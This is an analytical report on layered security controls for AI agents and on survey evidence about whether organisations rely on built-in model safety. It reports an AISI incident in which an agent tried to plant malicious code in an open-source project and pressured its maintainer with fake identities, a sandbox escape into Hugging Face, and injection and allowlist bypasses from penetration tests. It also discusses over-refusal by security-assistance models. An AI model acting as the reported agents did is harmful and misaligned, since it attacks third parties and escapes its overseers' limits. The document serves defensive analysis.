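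If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get through. If the second misses 80% of what the first misses, 8% get through, so the second filter adds little. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe combined with a classifier beat two classifiers combined, apparently because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's. A firm with one filter will therefore probably gain more from a different kind of control than from another filter.

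### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Isolation means running it in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an environment that limits a model's access to external systems. These controls work without recognising an attack, so they also work against new ones. But they can't stop an attacker from misusing access that the agent needs for its job, as happened when a note planted by Reco got a sales agent to search for another company's deals.

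Companies often set these limits up badly. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two commercial AI products that their team at IBM Research attacked in 2025. The first was an assistant that fixes bugs in code on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was allowed to run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands could start others, so the testers could run whatever they liked. The container around the assistant was also poorly isolated, and from inside it the testers could reach cloud storage that held copies of users' code.

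The second product was a platform on which customers built their own agents. It ran their code with few restrictions, and files remained between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's files. Two products are too few to estimate how common such faults are. But the first product's developers had assumed that cloud systems secure enough for ordinary applications would be secure enough for an agent, and other teams could easily make the same assumption.

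Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem in the company's own testing. In four cases, Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed one of the four cases. It later searched about 481 million and found no others as serious.

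Very few firms could search their logs on that scale. But a firm can try to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox before putting an agent there. This test takes a minute and would reveal this kind of mistake.

### The July 2026 incident at AISI

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what can happen when a sandbox isolates AI agents from an organisation's other systems but not from the internet. AISI was testing whether agents could break into simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the providers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

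AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

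No agent attacked AISI's own systems or tried to break out of the sandbox, so the incident doesn't show how strong the sandbox was. But little except the model's own judgement protected strangers on the internet, and that judgement failed in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The rate was about 21%, but it is probably much lower in ordinary use. The safeguards were off, the task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI hadn't thought it necessary with models trained to behave well.

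*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in a simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Asking a model whether an action is harmful is therefore not a dependable control, even if the model answers correctly.

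Blocking the connection would have stopped these attacks whatever the model believed about them. AISI (2026) likewise concludes that a test environment has to prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". In this case, people stopped the worst outcome. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's monitoring did not pick up the unusual traffic until 28 July. Staff then shut the tests down within an hour.

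### Human approval

An approval step lets a person review an agent's action before it happens. Shan, Xin and colleagues built one for the agent OpenClaw and tested it on 47 attack scenarios (*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, 2026). Their software lets harmless commands through, compares the rest with 35 patterns of risky behaviour, and holds suspicious ones until a person approves them.

Without the approval layer, 17% to 83% of attacks failed, depending mostly on the model running the agent. With the layer, 19.1% to 91.5% failed. The last column of this table, calculated from the study's results, shows the percentage of otherwise successful attacks that the layer stopped.

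| Model | Stopped without the layer | Stopped with it | Caught by the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 47 (83.0%) | 43 (91.5%) | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 (68.1%) | 34 (72.3%) | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23 (48.9%) | 31 (66.0%) | 8 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 (27.7%) | 15 (31.9%) | 2 of 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 (23.4%) | 12 (25.5%) | 1 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 (17.0%) | 9 (19.1%) | 1 of 39 |

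The layer helped least with the DeepSeek agent, which needed it most. It caught only one of the 39 attacks that got past the model. The 91.5% is therefore mainly a result for Claude, and a firm that adds the same layer to a weaker model shouldn't expect a figure close to that. Developers have since replaced most of these models, but the comparison still suggests that changing the model can improve security more than adding an approval step.

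The layer missed attacks that were disguised or spread over several harmless-looking steps, because it checked each action separately. Results were also poor for attempts to reach files outside the agent's assigned folder, which Shan and colleagues call sandbox escape. On average, only 17% of these attempts failed, and no model did better than 33%, or one of the three scenarios tested. The folder limit was also just a rule that the agent was supposed to follow, since the test system recorded most violations without blocking them. The result shows that models and pattern checks often miss violations of this boundary. Shan and colleagues recommend using a container, because the operating system then enforces the boundary even when the models and checks miss a violation.

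The study also did not test real human approvers, though such tests are planned, so its figures don't measure how often a busy employee would click "yes".

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and an attacker reaches the approval step once a year, an employee who works 250 days sees 12,499 harmless requests and one harmful one. Few people would read the last request as carefully as the first. The closest evidence from real use is Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude Code users turn approvals off more often than new users, which is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it.

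Even an attentive person can judge only what is on the screen. Eykholt and colleagues got instructions past users of the GitHub assistant by putting them in text that the model could read but people couldn't see. The assistant's developers had argued that anyone who asked it to look at a bug report was consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". Approval at the start of a task offers little protection, because the agent's actions haven't been decided yet and the user can't foresee them. The invoice firm would do better to approve each payment just before it goes out, with ordinary software rather than the model showing the recipient and the amount.

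The maintainer's refusal of Mythos 5's code shows that human review can work. But the maintainer was reviewing an unusual proposal from a stranger, which is very different from reviewing the fiftieth request of the day from one's own assistant. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

Finer rules are meant to reduce fatigue by letting safe actions go ahead automatically and showing people only the risky ones, but Eykholt and colleagues think their complexity makes mistakes more likely. When they examined OpenClaw in February 2026, its owner could set permissions for the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, with complicated rules about which setting overrides the others. An automatic check can find a badly written rule, but not a correctly written one that does something the owner didn't intend. They didn't count how often this happens.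 Still, a small firm is probably better off with a few broad rules, such as "this agent can't send email", than with a precise set that nobody fully understands.

### Authentication and network limits

Requiring a password is the simplest fix for the tens of thousands of open model servers on the internet. A login requirement is probably why Open WebUI so rarely answered strangers in Hou and colleagues' tests.

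Authentication doesn't stop an attacker who is an authorized user or works through one. A planted instruction reaches the agent after its user has logged in. On the platform for building agents, Eykholt and colleagues had only ordinary user access but could still run commands on the company's servers. The company behind the GitHub assistant also had monitoring, but it didn't flag the commands because they came from a trusted internal service, not an outside address.

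Limits on outgoing connections are more useful in such cases. If an agent can connect only to a short list of addresses, an attacker who controls it can't simply send the firm's files to another server. The platform for building agents had no such limit, and the testers could connect from the GitHub assistant's container to their own server.

An address list leaves the permitted addresses open, so an agent that has to send email can still leak data by email. Much of what Mythos 5 did in July took place on GitHub, which many coding agents need for legitimate work. A rule that allowed GitHub would have allowed most of it, unless the rule also distinguished downloading code from posting it. AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests and requires staff to justify internet access each time.

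### The costs

For the filters with the best results, computing is now a minor expense. The larger drawbacks of added controls are lost time and lost usefulness, which are harder to measure. If each of the 50 daily approvals takes 15 seconds, the employee spends about 12 minutes a day on them, plus the time lost whenever the agent waits for an answer.

AISI lost testing time because it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and could resume most of its evaluation work only about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Isolation can also make tests less informative. The Next Web (2026) reports that security specialists are debating whether to give test sandboxes some controlled internet access, because a model that can't go online may look less dangerous than it is. Ordinary businesses face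 a milder version of this problem, since an agent without internet access can't look anything up online.

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, complains of a "safety penalty", the work that security staff lose when a model refuses to help them because analysing an attack looks much like planning one. In its main example, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test sandbox in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. When Hugging Face's staff asked their usual hosted model to help investigate, it refused. They switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and this delayed their response.

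One case doesn't show how often this happens, and Cisco Talos gives no refusal rates, though it sensibly advises security teams to measure their own. Anthropic's 0.05% figure doesn't refute the complaint, because it is an average over all customers for filters on content about weapons of mass destruction. A team that examines malicious software all day would trigger cyber filters far more often than the average customer.

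The complaint is mostly about safeguards that suppliers impose. Cisco Talos accepts that models need safeguards but wants the organisation using a model to control them, so its argument partly supports added controls. It also notes that the safeguards don't hinder attackers, who can pick a model that doesn't refuse. Programs that give vetted users a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos, reduce the burden on those who qualify, but a firm that applies during a break-in may get its answer too late.

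Cisco Talos proposes, among other remedies, a gateway that detects refusals and automatically passes the request to a less restricted model that the firm controls. This would have saved Hugging Face time. It would also send every attack that the first model refused to a model much less likely to refuse. A milder version of this problem occurred when Fable 5.1 handed requests to the older Opus 4.8. A firm that wants such a fallback should restrict it to its security analysts and block access for any agent that reads outside text or has tools.

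## Whether belief in built-in safety shapes what organisations do

Surveys provide good evidence that many organisations using AI add few or no controls of their own. A common explanation is that these organisations believe the model is already secure. The surveys only partly support the claim that they hold this belief, and none tests whether it leads them to add fewer controls.

### How many organisations add controls

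The best figures on practice come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. The research company Ipsos questioned a representative sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, and 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to.

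The 24% may understate the share of AI users with such practices, because some businesses in the group hadn't started using AI. But the share among users is at most about 35%. About 21% of all businesses had already adopted AI tools, and businesses with AI practices made up about 7.4% of all businesses (24% of 31%). The share would reach 35% only if all of them were already users.

In early 2024 the figure was 40%, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), which covered 350 businesses, 239 of them using AI. That survey deliberately included many medium and large firms, covered only selected sectors and left its results unweighted. It therefore doesn't represent businesses in general, and the difference between the figures doesn't show a decline. Among users that had bought off-the-shelf AI products, 31% had AI-specific practices, compared with 63% of those that had paid another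 company to develop their AI, though there were only 35 users in the second group.

Businesses that say they have security practices for AI may do little to secure it themselves. When DSIT asked the 150 businesses that had or planned such practices to describe them, 29% couldn't. The most common answer was firewalls, given by 27%, while 6% named protection built into the software, counting the supplier's safeguards as a practice of their own.

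On the other hand, some businesses have people check AI output, though they may not think of this as a security control. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, based on interviews with 3,500 businesses in early 2025, found that 84% of those using AI said people did at least some checking of its output. They were probably looking for mistakes more than attacks. But only 7% of the businesses using AI had agents, and when a model only drafts text, having a person read the draft is a reasonable safeguard.

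Two industry surveys from 2026 cover larger or more security-minded organisations. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 IT and security professionals whose organisations use AI or plan to. The SANS Institute sells security training, and the security vendor Backslash sponsored the survey. The other is IBM's yearly data breach study, which the Ponemon Institute carried out at 602 organisations that had had a breach. Only 40% used access controls on AI models and data, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). IBM sells such controls. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) notes that the study's sample isn't statistical and probably favours organisations with mature security programmes.

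| Survey | Who answered | Share with AI-specific controls |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT, early 2024 | 239 UK businesses using AI | 40% had some practice |
| DSIT and the Home Office, late 2025 | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | 24% had some practice |
| Bromiley, 2026 | 536 IT and security professionals | 36% had a formal AI risk programme |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | 40% had access controls on AI |

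The survey questions differ too much to rank the results, but in every survey fewer than half of the respondents reported the control. Senior staff may also give more favourable answers. In a separate SANS survey of 57 security leaders, 50% reported a formal programme. Bromiley treats the gap between 50% and 36% as a real difference in perception, but with only 57 leaders it is barely larger than chance could produce, and the two groups may not have worked for the same organisations.

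### What organisations believe

The 2024 survey asked businesses whether they expected any specific security requirements or features to be built into AI companies' models and systems. Of the 350 businesses, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. Another 11% expected data protection and privacy, and 3% said security was already built in.

A business might say no because it trusts its suppliers enough to demand nothing from them, because it expects nothing good from them, or because it has never considered the question. The last reason seems the most likely for most businesses. A third of businesses couldn't answer, and 9% of those using AI couldn't name the product they used. Businesses with fewer than ten employees were the most likely to say no, at 47%, and they rarely have anyone who would consider the question. In the later survey, the person responsible for security had an IT job in only 3%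 of these businesses.

A manager who has never asked whether a model is secure may behave exactly like one who is sure that it is. Better information could correct a mistaken belief, but a manager who isn't thinking about security probably won't read it, so a safe default would help them more.

Trust in suppliers looks much more common in a question about software in general. When DSIT and the Home Office asked what part security plays in buying new software, 38% of businesses chose the answer that it isn't a major concern because they buy from established companies. Only 22% considered security to a large extent, and 12% didn't consider it at all. Much of the gap between this 38% and the 3% in 2024 probably comes from the question format. In 2024 businesses seem to have answered in their own words, whereas here they could pick from a list, and this option included a reason. Someone who never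 thinks about security might well pick it because it sounds more responsible than admitting they don't consider security.

In 100 longer interviews after its 2025 survey, DSIT found that some businesses do believe in built-in safety. They trusted AI systems a great deal, often because they thought developers had tested them rigorously and made them store data securely. Some felt safer with widely used systems or big brand names. Many others expressed only cautious trust, and DSIT doesn't say how many fell into each group. Businesses that didn't use AI were more likely to distrust it. Some of the wariest organisations may therefore never adopt AI, which would make users more trusting than organisations as a whole.

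In the SANS survey of security professionals, 47% trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27% in 2025, while 69% of organisations ran AI-specific assessments of outside suppliers. Bromiley argues that both can be true of the same organisations only if the assessments are a form-filling exercise, but that goes too far. An organisation might assess a start-up carefully and trust Microsoft without an audit. The overlap could also be as small as $69 + 47 - 100 = 16$ percentage points, if both figures are shares of all respondents.

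### Whether the belief is the reason

If belief in built-in safety stops organisations from adding controls, organisations that hold this belief should have fewer controls than similar organisations that don't. Neither UK survey reports controls separately for the two groups, so the evidence is indirect.

Buyers of off-the-shelf products fit the claim that organisations do less when they believe safety is built in. In 2024, 17% of them expected data protection to be built in, compared with 11% of all businesses, and they were less likely to have practices of their own. But they were also more likely to say that AI wasn't used widely enough to need specific measures, a reason unrelated to trust in the supplier. The smallest firms don't fit the claim, because they were the most likely to expect nothing from suppliers, yet only 31% of those using AI had practices for it.

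Firm size could produce a link between belief and controls even if belief had no effect. Suppose 60 of 100 small firms and 20 of 100 large ones believe their AI is secure as supplied. Suppose also that 20% of the small firms and 70% of the large ones have added controls, whether they believe this or not. Overall, 26 of the 80 believers would have added controls (about 33%), compared with 64 of the 120 non-believers (about 53%), because more of the believers are small firms.

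| | Believers | Believers with controls | Doubters | Doubters with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 60 | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| Large firms | 20 | 14 | 80 | 56 |
| All firms | 80 | 26 (33%) | 120 | 64 (53%) |

A survey of these 200 firms would find that those doubting built-in safety were far more likely to have controls, but changing the mind of every firm that believes in it would add no controls.

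Businesses mostly give reasons other than belief in built-in safety for not having AI practices. DSIT asked those without such practices, and those not intending to have any, why not. The main answers were that they hadn't considered it or didn't know enough (14%), that they didn't use AI for anything sensitive (14%), that AI wasn't widely used enough (11%), and that their general security practices covered it (10%). Trust in the supplier wasn't among the main answers. People don't always know or admit their reasons, though, and trust in a supplier may be why some had never considered the question.

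About ten businesses (3%) said that security was already built in, while roughly 140 had no AI practices or didn't intend to have any. Even if all ten were among the 140 and would otherwise have added controls, their belief would explain only about 7% of the 140 cases, though the share could be higher if other businesses held the same belief without stating it.

The SANS surveys don't suggest that trust replaces controls either. While trust in unaudited vendors rose by 20 percentage points in a year, the share of organisations assessing suppliers rose from 57% to 69%, and the share with a formal programme hardly changed. But this is weak evidence, because the surveys didn't track the same organisations and news of attacks could have prompted more assessments.

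An organisation can also knowingly accept a weakness, so it can end up exposed without any false belief that a product is secure. In an interview for DSIT and the Home Office, an interviewee from a medium-sized business said it had bought a customer-management system that didn't support multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password, even though the interviewee had pointed this out beforehand. The system wasn't an AI product.

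### Size, habits, stakes and cost

Organisation size is the strongest rival explanation, because larger organisations do more of nearly every kind of security work, including work unrelated to AI. In the 2025/2026 survey, 72% of large businesses had carried out a cyber risk assessment, compared with 30% of businesses overall. Nearly half of large businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, but only 12% of businesses with fewer than ten employees did. A small firm that does little to secure its email or laptops may also do little to secure its chatbot, whatever it believes about AI.

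Organisations may also skip AI-specific controls because they rely on their general security, rather than because they believe AI products are safe by default. A firm that uses a provider's chat page may be right that its existing logins and device security cover most of the risk. But DSIT found that businesses with AI practices were more likely to have general security measures. Of these businesses, 87% had a formal policy on cyber risk, compared with 72% of all businesses, and 83% had a continuity plan that covered cyber security, compared with 67%. If firms commonly used general controls instead of AI-specific ones, we would expect the reverse. Organisations that are careful about general security seem to be careful about AI too, although some may still be relying on general controls alone without this showing in the overall figures.

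Low stakes probably also explain much of why organisations do little about AI security. Among UK businesses that had experienced a breach or attack, the median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and only about one in 20 put the cost above £4,000. Most of these attacks were phishing, and the figures may miss data leaks that businesses didn't notice. But a manager whose last incident cost nothing has little reason to spend money on AI security, whether or not they believe the model is safe.

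None of these surveys included a direct question about whether cost had stopped a business from adding AI controls. A lack of skills may be a bigger obstacle than cost. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 54% of businesses using AI said that limited skills had held back wider adoption, while 25% said that the cost was too high. A firm without the skills to use AI widely probably lacks the skills to secure it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies, also identifies limited training and uneven support from employers as major barriers, but it covers responsible AI in general, not security specifically.

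Organisations also can't secure tools they don't know about, and staff often use AI without approval, a practice known as shadow AI. An employee who pastes a contract into a free chatbot may well believe it is safe, but an employer unaware of the tool has no belief about its safety. Emerging Europe reports that security incidents involving shadow AI reached 43% in IBM's study, up from 20% a year earlier. In the SANS survey, 63% of respondents named poor visibility into where AI models are used as a governance challenge.

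### Developers who decide how closely to watch an agent

The closest evidence on whether belief in built-in safety changes behaviour comes from individual developers rather than organisations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant an agent permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 55.1% said so if safeguards limited risky actions.

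But more respondents were reassured by their own controls. 82.2% were more likely to grant an agent permission when it worked in an isolated environment, and 81.3% when its access had clear limits. That is often sensible, since an agent in a sandbox can do less damage. It also means that controls can produce trust. One business in DSIT's interviews had "a lot of trust" in AI, on condition that people oversaw it and vetted it thoroughly first. A researcher who saw only survey answers showing both trust and controls in that business couldn't tell which came first.

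The 57.0% also combines trust in a vendor's reputation with trust from the developer's own experience of the tool, because the question covered both. Experience seems to have a strong effect. About a third of respondents (31.8%) oversaw an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 33.6% had become less careful about permission requests over time. A manager quoted in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of security operations staff, similarly says that people use the tool every day, it works, and eventually "they skip the review, because it's easier".

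Users can come to trust an agent because it has worked well for them, and this trust may be harder to correct than belief in a supplier's claims. A user who has seen an agent summarise 500 invoices without a mistake can reasonably trust it not to make ordinary errors on that task. But if none of the invoices contained a planted instruction, the user has no evidence of how the agent would handle one, and may assume without noticing that it would resist attacks too.

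Some people skip checks even though they don't believe the agent is safe. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that trusting a tool "doesn't mean it does what it claims to", but reads nothing when a delivery is due in three hours. Another approves requests without much thought when rushed. An accurate warning about the agent's weaknesses would probably change little for these developers, but fewer and better-chosen approval requests might help.

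All of this evidence is self-reported, from volunteers who may have had unusually strong opinions about permissions. The study didn't observe anyone making a decision, and it concerns individuals, whose employers may set the rules. It makes it plausible that belief in built-in safety shapes part of what developers do, but it can't show how often an organisation decides against a control because it trusts its supplier.

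### A study that could separate the explanations

An experiment could test the claim directly. Researchers would recruit firms that were about to start using the same AI product and divide them at random into three groups. One would receive the supplier's accurate description of the product's protections. Another would receive the same description with a plain account of what the protections don't cover, for example that they can't determine which employee may see which file. The third would receive the description and free help setting up controls. Random assignment would make the firms' size, budget and data sensitivity similar across the groups.

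The researchers would ask each firm how secure it thought the product was, and inspect its settings three months later. If the plain account lowered the firms' confidence and they added more controls than the first group, belief would be affecting what firms do. If it lowered their confidence but their settings stayed the same, something other than belief would be stopping them from adding controls. If only the free help made a difference, the obstacle would probably be cost or skill.

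Such a study needn't be enormous. Suppose 24% of firms add controls without the extra information, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 34% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of firms needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.24 \times 0.76 + 0.34 \times 0.66]}{(0.34-0.24)^2} \approx 319,$$

or about 960 in all. DSIT's interviewers reached 3,500 businesses, though only about one in six used AI, and inspecting settings takes much more time than a phone call.

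A cheaper study could follow the same firms for two years, recording their beliefs first and their controls later. That would help show which came first, but it couldn't rule out every other explanation, such as wary firms having managers who are careful about everything.

### Choosing a safer model instead of adding a control

Some organisations think about security but treat their choice of product as the main safeguard. A charity told DSIT and the Home Office that it uses "closed-source AI" so that its data is "sort of held internally". This may be a mistake, because "closed-source" means only that the maker keeps the model's weights and code private. If the model is an ordinary hosted one, the user's text still goes to the provider. The charity may have a private installation or a contract that restricts what the provider does with its data, but the protection would then come from that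 arrangement rather than from the model being closed-source.

IBM found similar rates of security incidents in open-source and third-party vendor deployments and concluded that security depends on how organisations manage AI once they have it. The finding counts against the idea that buying from a vendor is enough. But all the organisations in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, and those that run open-source AI may have more skilled staff to protect it, which could hide a real difference in risk. Whether a model is open-source or from a vendor is also a poor measure of how safe it is, since models within each group differ greatly in how well they resist attack.

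According to Emerging Europe, the two most common types of incident in IBM's study were cloud misconfigurations and compromised connections to other software, at 27% each. A better model doesn't prevent either type. For example, if a firm leaves its storage open to the internet, strangers can read the files without using the model.

Shan and colleagues' tests of an approval layer suggest that the model can matter more than an added control when an attack works by giving the agent harmful instructions. It can therefore be reasonable to choose a safer model instead of adding a weak filter or approval layer, since all of them are meant to keep the agent from carrying out such instructions. A safer model can't replace a limit on access, which works even when the model follows a harmful instruction.

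Access limits also last longer. A firm that chose a model because of its test results has to check those results again whenever the provider changes the model or its safeguards. A limit in the firm's own software, such as giving the agent no way to send email, still applies whichever model is running.

A safer model may also lead people to check less, as the developers' answers suggest. Suppose an agent follows 4 in every 100 planted instructions and its user catches half of the resulting actions, so two do harm. With a better model, the agent follows only 1 in 100, but the user stops checking, so one does harm. Switching models would increase harm only if the user had been catching more than three-quarters of the harmful actions, which seems unlikely for someone approving dozens of requests a day. It is more plausible for an accountant who compares every payment with the original order,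 and a firm with a check that effective should keep it when it changes models.
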